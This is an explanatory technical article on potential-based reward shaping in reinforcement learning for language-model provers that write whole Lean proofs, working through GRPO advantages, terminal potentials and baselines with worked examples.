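# Potential-based shaping for provers that write a whole proof at once

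## What are potential-based shaping and whole-proof generation?

Potential-based shaping is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. When the main reward is rare, people who train agents often add small extra rewards for signs of progress, but an agent may learn to collect these and neglect the task. Potential-based shaping adds extra rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The trainer assigns a score, called the potential, to every situation the agent can be in, and bases the extra rewards only on changes in that score.

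In whole-proof generation, a language model receives a theorem in a formal language and writes a complete proof in one pass. A separate program, the proof assistant, then accepts or rejects the proof. Training on that verdict gives each proof a reward of 1 or 0, and on hard theorems the reward is nearly always 0. Shaping rewards moves from one intermediate state to the next. This seems useful when success is so rare, but a proof that the proof assistant reads only once, at the end, does not seem to have intermediate states.

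### Lean, tactics and the kernel

Most AI provers write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so checking a proof is like checking that a piece of code returns a value of its declared type. Users mostly build these terms indirectly with tactics, which are commands that transform the goals that remain to be proved. The following proof adapts an example from Tanimoto's course *Introduzione alla formalizzazione della matematica in Lean* (2025).

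```
theorem chain (a b c : Prop) (ha : a)
    (hab : a → b) (hbc : b → c) : c := by
  apply hbc   -- the goal is now b
  apply hab   -- the goal is now a
  exact ha    -- no goals remain
```

The first two lines state the theorem, with three propositions, three assumptions (a holds, a implies b, b implies c) and the conclusion c. The word `by` starts the tactic proof, where the only goal at first is c. The first tactic applies `hbc`, the assumption that b implies c, which changes the goal from c to b. The second tactic changes the goal from b to a in the same way, and the third closes the proof because a is an assumption.

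*Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, defines the proof state as an ordered sequence of goals, each with its own local assumptions. A tactic fails if it can't make progress, and otherwise replaces the goal it worked on with zero or more subgoals. The number of goals can therefore increase on the way to a correct proof. For example, one standard way to prove "p and q" is to split it into two goals, p and q.

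Lean processes the text in stages, which the Reference sets out in *Elaboration and Compilation*. The parser turns characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator translates the tree into a much smaller core language, and running the tactics is part of this work: each tactic contributes a piece of the proof term. Along the way the elaborator records error messages and the proof state at each point in the text, a by-product from which *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) builds rewards for single tactics. The last stage is the kernel, a small program that checks the finished term against the rules of the type theory. Because of this division, a bug in a tactic can cause a baffling error message but can't get a false theorem accepted, provided the kernel itself is sound. (It hasn't always been. Lean has had a soundness bug, as the mathematics blog Xena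 notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).)

The kernel also checks a proof against the statement exactly as written. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, since Lean's natural numbers include 0 and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A prover trained on that statement would score 0 on every attempt, however good it was at mathematics.

### One tactic at a time, or everything at once

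*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of using a language model as a prover. In proof-step generation, the model proposes one tactic, Lean runs it, and the model receives the resulting goals before proposing the next. A tree search often keeps several partial proofs and selects which one to extend. In whole-proof generation, the model gets the theorem statement and writes the entire proof at once. This takes less computation because the model and the checker exchange much less information.

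The drawback is that the model must predict the goals each tactic will face, because Lean has not yet computed them. This is trivial in the three-line proof above. But after a tactic such as `simp`, which rewrites the goal using a library of lemmas, the exact form of the remaining goal can be hard to guess, and every later line depends on the guess. Xin and colleagues describe this danger as compounding errors, where a single misreading of the proof state can make the rest of the proof go wrong.

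Xin and colleagues' own system combines the two methods when it is proving. It can write a whole proof, cut the text at Lean's first error, append the current goals as a comment and continue from there, with a tree search choosing where to cut. In training, though, it received only an outcome reward, which was 1 for a proof that Lean verified and 0 for any other. Xin and colleagues used about 4,500 theorems and sampled 32 proofs for each, with a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per proof. They then tested how many theorems the model could solve within 128 attempts each, in the mode where it reasons in comments as it writes. Reinforcement learning raised the share solved from 50.4% to 51.6% on miniF2F, a test set of high-school competition problems, and from 15.9% to 18.2% on ProofNet, which draws on undergraduate textbooks. The reported spreads are around half a point, so the first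 gain is small and the second fairly solid.

The leading provers of 2026 reason at length, call Lean as a tool and revise their proofs after reading the errors, rather than writing a proof in one pass without feedback. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, from July 2026, describes a model trained partly by submitting a proof, receiving the compiler's feedback and trying again until the proof compiles or the budget runs out. The model was also trained to edit files and query Lean for goals and errors, as a human developer would. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, it solved 44 with a budget of 50,000 tokens per attempt and 587 with 4 million. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports all 672 solved by August. Its proofs averaged 2,538 calls to Lean, about six hours and 924 lines of code, and every problem took at least four calls. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at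 Putnam 2025* lists one solution that took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens and contains 561 tactics.

Such systems still use whole-proof generation. In Leanstral's first training environment, for instance, every submission is a complete proof that receives its own verdict. Generating a proof in a single pass is the simplest case, and the one where the lack of intermediate states is most severe.

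### Learning from one verdict per proof

Xin and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In its outcome form, which uses nothing but a final score, it works as follows. For each theorem the model samples a group of G proofs, and the checker gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. Each proof then gets a group-relative advantage, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

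Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token of proof i carries the same weight Aᵢ. The update makes those tokens more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. To keep the model from moving too far, the training objective gives no further benefit for changing a token's probability past a set limit in one round, and it includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model (the KL term).

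PPO, an older algorithm, subtracts a prediction of the eventual reward instead of the group mean. It trains a second network, the critic, to make this prediction at each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* drops the critic because it is typically about as large as the model itself and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

With rewards of 0 and 1, if a share p of the group is accepted, each accepted proof gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each rejected proof gets −√(p/(1 − p)). If Lean accepts 16 of 32 proofs, the advantages are +1 and −1. If it accepts only 2, each accepted proof gets about +3.87 and each rejected proof about −0.26, so an accepted proof has much more weight when acceptances are rare.

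Within a proof, however, every token gets the same weight. If a rejected proof has forty tactics and only the last is wrong, because of a typing error, training lowers the probability of all its tokens with the same weight as those of a proof from the same group that was nonsense from the first line. Likewise, training raises the probability of a pointless detour in an accepted proof along with everything around it. Over enough samples this corrects itself, because sound tactics appear more often in accepted proofs than in rejected ones, but the correction is slow when few proofs are accepted.

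When no proof in a group succeeds, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the verdicts contribute nothing to the update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) points out that the same happens when every proof succeeds, and that only the KL term then remains. Failure is the more worrying case. If the model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each try, all 32 tries in a group fail about 3% of the time. This rises to 72% if the chance is 1%, and to 97% if it is 0.1%.

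Experiments by He and colleagues show how common this is. They trained on 9,600 theorems, nearly all of which an earlier search, using a great deal of compute, had shown to be solvable. Before any further training, their starting model solved 7,707 of them with 32 samples per theorem. The other 1,893 groups, about a fifth, contained no accepted proof, so the model could learn nothing from them. To address this, He and colleagues collected samples in a buffer and updated the model only when the buffer held enough with nonzero advantages, which avoids wasted updates but not wasted sampling. Xin and colleagues had earlier addressed the problem by keeping only theorems on which their model already had a moderate success rate. Both remedies avoid theorems the model can't yet prove, which are the ones a better prover would need to learn from.

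It is tempting, then, to reward a failed proof for how far it got.

### How extra reward goes wrong

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The action leads to a next state s′, which may depend partly on chance, and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher expected total of discounted rewards from any state.

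A prover that works one tactic at a time fits this framework well. The state is the list of open goals with their assumptions, the action is a tactic, and Lean supplies the next state. The reward is 1 for the tactic that completes the proof and 0 for every earlier tactic. With γ = 1, a long proof earns the same return as a short one.

Shaping replaces the reward R with R + F, where F is the extra reward for each move, and leaves the states and actions unchanged. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) is the standard warning about choosing F carelessly. Its agent had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In the first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, because it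 earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle's problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move in either direction loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. Riding straight from the first position gives −3 + 100 = 97. If each step forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward nets 2 points, a step back still loses 1, and going forward and back gains 1. Adding another such loop improves any plan that reaches the goal, so the rider does best by looping forever and never reaching it.

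The repair is to subtract as much for a step back as the trainer adds for a step forward. The four positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also gets 9, and the trainer adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A forward step still earns the bonus of 3, but a backward step now loses 3, so a loop lowers the score by 2, as it did before the bonus was added. The direct ride scores 106, which is 9 more than the original 97, and every other route from the first position to the goal also gains exactly 9.

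If a prover were given a small reward for each tactic that Lean accepts, a proof padded with true but useless facts would score higher than a short one. The bicycle agent that rode in circles to collect rewards for moving toward its goal failed in a similar way, although a prover can't circle back to an earlier state because its text only grows.

### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general result. A shaping reward is potential-based if there is some function Φ, which assigns a number to each state and depends on nothing else, such that for every move

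F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that if F has this form, the shaped task and the original task have exactly the same optimal policies for any Φ and any environment. If F does not have this form, some choice of transitions and rewards makes the shaping lead the agent to a policy that is suboptimal for the original task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, when γ = 1, the shaping rewards around any closed loop of states must sum to zero.

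The first half has a short proof, which Klassen lays out. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside it. The result is the defining equation of the shaped task, and its solution is

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Because the correction Φ(s) does not depend on the action, shaping shifts the scores of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the best action stays the best. The same identity holds if the agent then follows any fixed policy instead of the optimal one, so shaping also keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal.

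When γ = 1, Klassen requires the potential of the final state to be zero. The guarantee depends on this terminal potential being the same however the episode ends. If a failed attempt that looks good ended with a higher potential than one that looks bad, the prover would get extra reward for looking good, which could change which behaviour is best.

The second half is a claim about all environments taken together, so other kinds of extra reward can still be harmless in a particular task. Doubling all the rewards, for example, does not change which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises, for each given task, the full set of reward changes that preserve its optimal policies. A trainer who knows the environment well may therefore find safe bonuses that are not potential-based, but has to prove them safe case by case.

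The theorem also does not guarantee that shaping will help, since it holds for useless potentials as well as good ones. Klassen observes that the ideal choice would be Φ(s) = V(s), the total reward an optimal agent can expect from s onwards. The best action in any state would then have a shaped score of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead. This function isn't known at the outset, so in practice it has to be approximated. In the 1999 paper's experiments, an agent crossed a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted step took it about 0.8 of a step closer to the goal on average. The potential used was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

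For a Lean prover that works tactic by tactic, a crude potential of this kind is minus the number of open goals. Lean's official tutorial proves "p and (q and p)" from the assumptions p and q, and with γ = 1 the shaping rewards along that proof come out like this:

| Tactic | Open goals afterwards | Potential | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | −1 | |
| split "p and (q and p)" | 2 | −2 | −1 |
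| prove p | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| split "q and p" | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| prove q | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| prove p | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Both splits are correct, but each loses a point, so the potential is a poor guide at those steps. The later tactics regain the points, and the total is +1. If the prover instead gives up after the first split, it has lost 1 point, but moving from two open goals (potential −2) to the end of the episode (potential 0) earns it 2, so the total is again +1. The finished proof and the abandoned one therefore differ only in Lean's verdict, as the theorem implies. However, the prover also receives a number after each tactic, which a learning algorithm can use.

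A prover that writes the whole proof at once produces the same five tactics, which would go through the same goals. But Lean computes those goals only after the prover has written the last token, and an outcome reward doesn't use them.

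## What remains of shaping when a proof is one action scored once?

If training uses only Lean's final pass-or-fail result, the simplest way to model whole-proof generation is as an episode with one step. The theorem is the starting state and the only state in which the model chooses an action. That action is the entire text of the proof, whether it has three lines or 900. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't.

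Potential-based shaping still applies when a whole proof is one action, because there is one transition to shape, from the theorem to the end of the episode. The easiest way to find the extra reward is to add up the shaping rewards for an episode of any length, then set the length to one.

### Adding up the shaping rewards

Suppose an episode starts in state s₀, passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in s_T after T steps. The move from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ earns a shaping reward of γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ). Because the return multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, this move contributes

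γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ).

For an episode of three steps, the contributions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)].

The terms with Φ(s₁) cancel, and so do the terms with Φ(s₂), which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Longer episodes work the same way. Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum "telescopes" to

total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start).

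This is why the finished and abandoned proofs of "p and (q and p)" both received +1 in total. Each began with a potential of −1 and ended with 0.

With a single action, T = 1 and the total shaping reward is γΦ(end) − Φ(theorem). There are no potentials in between, so the trainer chooses only the potentials of the theorem and the ending. The effect of shaping depends on whether the ending has the same potential for every proof.

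### When every proof ends with a potential of zero

With a terminal potential of zero, the extra reward is −Φ(theorem). The trainer could set Φ(theorem) to a good estimate of the probability that the model proves the theorem, which is close to the ideal potential in the 1999 theory. But the trainer fixes this value before the model writes its first token, so a correct proof and an incorrect one get the same extra reward.

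In GRPO this extra reward cancels exactly. Suppose the model samples four proofs of a theorem with Φ(theorem) = 0.3, and Lean accepts one of them:

| | Accepted proof | Each rejected proof | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| With shaping | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.05 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

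Shaping lowers each reward by 0.3 and the mean by 0.3, so the differences from the mean do not change, and neither does their spread. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G. The advantages are then 1.5 and −0.5, again with or without shaping.)

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write the advantage for any group in terms of differences between rewards. The numerator is the average of the differences rᵢ − rⱼ between one proof's reward and the others', and the denominator depends only on the squares of such differences. Adding the same number to every reward changes none of these differences, so the advantage stays the same. This holds even if the trainer gives every theorem its own potential, because GRPO compares a proof only with other proofs of the same theorem.

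Shaping therefore does nothing for groups in which every proof fails, which is where a trainer would most want it. Four rewards of −0.3 give the same zero advantages as four rewards of 0.

Other algorithms handle rewards differently, but the objective they are trying to maximise has the same property. Write J for a model's expected reward over the training theorems. With shaping, the expected reward is

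J_shaped = J − (average of Φ over the training theorems).

The average is the same for every model, since the trainer chooses the theorems. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) makes this point about reinforcement learning in general, noting that the initial state does not depend on the policy. If one model proves 30% of the theorems and another proves 20%, their expected rewards differ by 0.1 both before and after shaping. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including which one is best.

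The 1999 theorem is about policies that can choose any action in each state, but a neural network of a given size can represent only some of these policies. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) addresses a similar gap for agents that see only the part of a grid world around them. It points out that the telescoping sum holds for each path separately, and therefore holds on average for any policy that produces those paths, whatever information the policy uses. By the same reasoning, shaping doesn't change the ranking of the provers a language model can represent, even if the ideal prover isn't among them.

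The KL term, which penalises drift from the reference model, does not alter this. In the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL term, shaping subtracts a constant from the reward and leaves the penalty alone. Vojnovic and Yun give the policy that maximises this objective. It assigns a proof y of theorem x the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible proofs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting Φ(theorem) from every reward multiplies each numerator by exp(−Φ(theorem)/β). It multiplies Z by the same factor, so every probability stays as it was. The factor can be extreme. With Φ(theorem) = 0.3 and β = 0.02, the penalty coefficient that Xin and colleagues used, it is about three ten-millionths, and it still cancels.

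Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's optimum has a different formula, because its normalised rewards and penalty term change the balance between reward and reference model. Shaping still doesn't affect the optimum, since Φ(theorem) cancels out of the advantages and doesn't appear in the penalty.

Φ(theorem) can still act as a baseline, a number that an algorithm subtracts from the return to make its updates less noisy. For example, an algorithm that weights each sampled proof by its raw reward gives accepted proofs a weight of 1 and rejected ones 0. If the model proves a theorem nine times out of ten, setting Φ(theorem) = 0.9 changes these weights to 0.1 and −0.9, so the expected outcome causes a small update and the surprising one a large update. Subtracting the same number from every weight doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible proofs must add up to 1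 and so can't all rise or fall together. But GRPO already subtracts the group mean, which estimates the same success rate from the samples.

### When the terminal potential depends on the proof

A trainer who wants the extra reward to distinguish between proofs has only one place left to put the distinction, the potential of the ending. Suppose each finished proof has its own potential, higher for proofs that look more promising. With γ = 1 the extra reward is

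Φ(finished proof) − Φ(theorem),

which is a new reward on finished proofs, plus a constant.

In the group of four above, suppose one rejected proof looks promising and has a terminal potential of 0.6, while the other three proofs, including the accepted one, have 0. The shaped rewards are 0.7 for the accepted proof, 0.3 for the promising one and −0.3 for the remaining two. The advantages become 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. Training now raises the probability of the promising proof, which it previously lowered, even though Lean rejected that proof.

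*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) identified this problem for tasks that end. In its example, an agent chooses between two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

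The cause is the γᵀΦ(end) term in the telescoped sum. The agent's actions affect where the episode ends, so this term can make some actions look better than others. Φ(start) can't influence the agent, because no action affects where the episode starts. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends in. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it on the next move. The last state has no next move, so any potential it has stays in the return.

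Grześ himself got this wrong earlier, when he proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move. In an episode with several steps, the sum of shaping rewards then stops one step early and leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the return. If two attempts differ in that potential, the agent still gets extra reward for one of them.

### Why any bonus can be called potential-based

For a prover with a single action, the condition on the ending is the whole content of the guarantee. Let b(y) be any bonus that a trainer might pay for a finished proof y. Set Φ(theorem) = 0 and Φ(y) = b(y)/γ. The shaping reward for writing y is then

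γΦ(y) − Φ(theorem) = γ · b(y)/γ − 0 = b(y).

So any bonus on finished proofs can be written as a difference in potentials, including a bonus for brevity, cheerful comments or fewer error messages. Even a penalty of 2 for every proof that Lean accepts has this form, although it would leave accepted proofs with a total of −1 and rejected ones with 0, which would train the model to fail. A potential-based bonus is therefore guaranteed to preserve which proofs are optimal only if the terminal potential is the same for every proof.

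This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which allows any potential, because the episode ends at a different point in each case. For tasks without discounting, Ng and colleagues place the zero potential in a single absorbing state, which the agent eventually enters and never leaves. If each finished proof is to be a state with its own potential, the episode needs one more move, from the finished proof to this absorbing state. The shaping reward for that move is γ · 0 − b(y)/γ, which is worth −b(y) after one step of discounting and so cancels the whole bonus. A trainer who stops counting reward when the proof is finished leaves out this deduction, so the bonus remains.

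The same freedom exists within a proof. For example, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* builds a potential backwards from the rewards each finished proof received, but explicitly claims no guarantee of optimality.

The condition is easy to overlook in other settings. *PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026) trains a model to place capacitors on a chip. As in whole-proof generation, the reward comes only at the end, when the simulator scores the finished layout. The potential is higher for layouts that put capacitors near a measuring point without crowding them together. In the main text, Yang writes that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any Φ because the total shaping reward depends only on the endpoints. But one endpoint is the finished layout, which the model chooses, and the potential as defined differs from layout to layout. Unless the training code sets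 the last potential to zero, the shaping favors some layouts over others. That bias may be sensible, and its weight shrinks during training, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policy is unchanged.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) builds the condition into the potential. The potential comes from a neural network that learns which of two images shows a state closer to the goal, but the formula returns 0 for every terminal state, whatever the network's output. Müller and Kudenko can therefore use a small, error-prone model to label the images, because a bad potential can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

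### What a varying ending changes, and why someone might want it

A terminal potential that varies can leave the best prover unchanged but alter the ranking of provers that sometimes fail. If accepted proofs get a total of 1 and no rejected proof gets more than 0.4, a prover that always succeeds still has the highest possible reward. But suppose one model proves 30% of its theorems and writes worthless text for the rest, while another proves 10% and gets 0.4 for each failure. Their expected rewards are 0.30 and 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so training would push toward the second model, even though it proves a third as many theorems.

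Such a bonus can have a large effect even with a penalty for leaving the reference model. Suppose two rejected proofs are equally likely under the reference model, but one has a terminal potential 0.1 higher than the other's. With β = 0.02 in the KL objective above, the optimal policy makes that proof e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other.

Some researchers deliberately accept a changed objective. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks that give a reward only on reaching a goal. If shaping leaves the total return unchanged, all failed episodes have the same return, however close they came to the goal. The paper therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes to speed up learning, and gives up the guarantee of an identical policy. This is reasonable when the bias is small or the trainer removes it later. For a prover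 with one action, a potential can affect what GRPO learns only if it is non-zero at the end of the episode. The trainer then has to justify the bonus separately, as a reward for the kind of failed proof they want to see more often.

### A constant ending and the length of the proof

If γ = 1, a terminal potential need not be zero. Grześ shows that it can be any constant C shared by every ending, because the total shaping reward is then C − Φ(start) for every episode. With a single action, a shared constant is harmless at any discount, because every proof takes one step and the total is γC − Φ(theorem).

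Things change when the discount is below 1 and proofs have different numbers of steps, as they do if each tactic counts as a step. The ending then contributes γᵀC, which depends on the length T. Take γ = 0.99 and C = 1, and compare two attempts at the same theorem:

| | Discounted outcome reward | Contribution of the ending | Total, before subtracting Φ(start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up after 1 tactic | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
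| Accepted proof of 100 tactics | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

Giving up immediately earns more than proving the theorem. A negative constant instead rewards the prover for delaying the end.

A trainer can shift the range of the potentials by adding a constant c to all of them except the terminal potential, which stays at zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that this lowers the total reward of every completed episode by exactly c, regardless of its length.

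Grześ's rule applies to any state where an episode actually stops, even if other episodes continue from it, so it also covers episodes that run out of time. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's navigation tasks, an agent that has not finished after 324 steps keeps the potential of the state where it stopped. Discounting with γ = 0.99 shrinks this leftover to about 4% of its size, so it hardly matters, but without discounting it would count in full. The equivalent for a prover is a proof that hits the token limit halfway through a line, which must therefore end with the same potential as every other proof.

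## Can shaping help if the proof is treated as a sequence of steps?

If a proof is treated as a single action, potential-based shaping either cancels out or becomes a new reward for finished proofs. But a language model writes its proof one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so a trainer can treat the same proof as an episode with hundreds of steps and give each step its own potential.

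### The prefix as the state

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) give the usual form of this description in *VinePPO*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which is appended to form the next state. Every reward is zero except the last, which is the verdict on the finished text. For a prover, the state is therefore a prefix made up of the theorem statement and the part of the response written so far.

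An action can also be a whole tactic. The log-probability of a tactic is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so giving a tactic a training weight is the same as giving that weight to each of its tokens.

Transitions between prefixes are deterministic, since appending a token to a text has only one result. The text only grows, so the possible proofs of a theorem form a tree that branches at every token, with only one path to each prefix.

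These states exist even though Lean checks the proof only at the end. The trainer updates the model after the proof is finished, and can compute the potential of every prefix then, for instance by having Lean list the open goals after each tactic. The prover isn't given those goals while it writes, but shaping doesn't require that.

The tree also makes it easy to write bonuses as potentials. Suppose a trainer wants to give a bonus of 0.1 for every tactic. Because each prefix has a single history, the trainer can set its potential to 0.1 times the number of tactics so far, and each tactic then raises the potential by 0.1. With a terminal potential of zero, however, a proof with n tactics loses 0.1 × n when it ends, so padding the proof doesn't increase the total reward.

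### Shaping becomes a baseline

GRPO and PPO are policy-gradient algorithms, which raise or lower the probability of each sampled token according to a weight. In REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, the weight is the return from that token to the end of the episode.

Let R be the outcome reward, with γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero. If the episode ends in state s_T, the shaped return from step t is

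R + [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + [Φ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + … + [0 − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = R − Φ(sₜ).

All the later potentials cancel. The weight on token t therefore depends only on the verdict and on Φ(sₜ), the potential of the prefix where the model chose that token, so Φ(sₜ) is a baseline.

A baseline does not change the average update, for the same reason that Φ(theorem) did not, but the argument now applies separately at each prefix. Suppose the model chooses `simp` with probability 0.75 and `ring` with probability 0.25, and a small change in a parameter would move 0.01 of probability from `ring` to `simp`. The update uses the gradient of the log-probability, which is the change in probability divided by the probability. This is 0.01/0.75 when the model samples `simp` and −0.01/0.25 when it samples `ring`. Weighted by how often each occurs, these become 0.01 and −0.01, which sum to zero. Multiplying both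 by the same Φ(sₜ) leaves the sum at zero.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general proof and remarks that a baseline is not a reward-shaping term, because it should not change what the agent is optimising. Shaping in general can change the objective, but potential-based shaping does not, and here it is the same subtraction as the baseline. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged whenever all endings share the same potential, with or without discounting, and lists this among the method's limitations.

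This is a serious limitation for hard theorems. If the model has no chance of proving a theorem, the average update from the verdicts is zero, and it stays zero with any potential. Shaping does make individual updates nonzero, because it gives each token in a rejected proof the weight −Φ(sₜ). These updates cancel over many samples, so for such a theorem shaping adds only noise, even though it can look like learning from failure.

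*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) puts the equivalence to practical use. It shows that the log-probabilities of a model trained on expert demonstrations equal a hidden task reward plus the change in a value function. REINFORCE without discounting avoids the difficult task of estimating that value function, because it enters the return only as −V(sₜ) and so does not affect the average update.

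### Why value is the natural potential

Since shaping here can only change the noise, the best potential is the one that reduces it most. The obvious candidate is value, the probability that the current model completes a given prefix into an accepted proof. Suppose the values before three tactics are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8:

| | Tactic 1 | Tactic 2 | Tactic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the tactic | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
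| Shaped reward if Lean accepts the proof | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Shaped reward if Lean rejects the proof | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Return if Lean accepts the proof | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Return if Lean rejects the proof | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The rewards locate the mistake in the rejected proof. The first two tactics each raised the chance of success by 0.3, and the last one lowered it from 0.8 to 0. An outcome reward alone would have given all three tactics the same return of 0.

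The returns are less precise than the shaped rewards, and in the rejected proof even the two good tactics have negative returns. But the returns equal the rewards on average. After the first tactic the model has a 50% chance of success, so the average return for that tactic is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3, which is its shaped reward. A learner that weights tactics by their returns needs many samples to estimate this average, while one that uses each tactic's own reward gets it immediately, provided that the values are right.

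Subtracting the value still reduces noise for a learner that uses returns. The average squared weight is a rough measure of this noise. At the third tactic, the model succeeds 80% of the time. With no baseline, the weight is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the average square is 0.8. Subtracting 0.2, the success rate from the start of the proof, lowers this to 0.52, and subtracting 0.8 lowers it to 0.16. GRPO's group mean estimates the success rate from the start, so a baseline for each prefix could improve on it, especially late in a proof.

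Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting actions by their advantage, the amount by which an action beats the model's average from that state, gives almost the lowest possible variance. That average is the state's value, and the baseline that minimizes variance is slightly different. For a single decision, *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) gives the optimal baseline as an average of the possible actions' expected returns, like the value, but with extra weight on actions with larger gradients.

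The ideal potential in the 1999 theory was instead the value of an optimal agent. For a prover, that would be 1 for every prefix that can be completed and 0 for every other, so a tactic would earn 0 if it left the proof completable and −1 if it made completion impossible. This would be excellent feedback if it could be computed, but as a baseline for a weak prover it can be worse than using no baseline.

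Gupta and colleagues prove that an over-optimistic potential can increase the variance, and say this is likely when an optimal value function is combined with a mediocre starting policy. For example, if the model succeeds 10% of the time from a completable prefix, the average squared weight is 0.10 with no baseline, 0.09 with the model's own value of 0.1 as the baseline, and 0.90 with the optimal agent's value of 1. If all the model's options have gradients of similar size, a potential adds noise when it exceeds twice the actual success rate. That rate is close to zero on hard theorems, so a potential has to be very accurate to help.

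### Shaping as a head start in Q-learning

Shaping can do more for other kinds of learner. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of Q(s, a), the best expected total reward after taking action a in state s. After each move, it shifts the entry for that move a fraction α of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping such a learner has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to its initial estimates and training it without shaping rewards.

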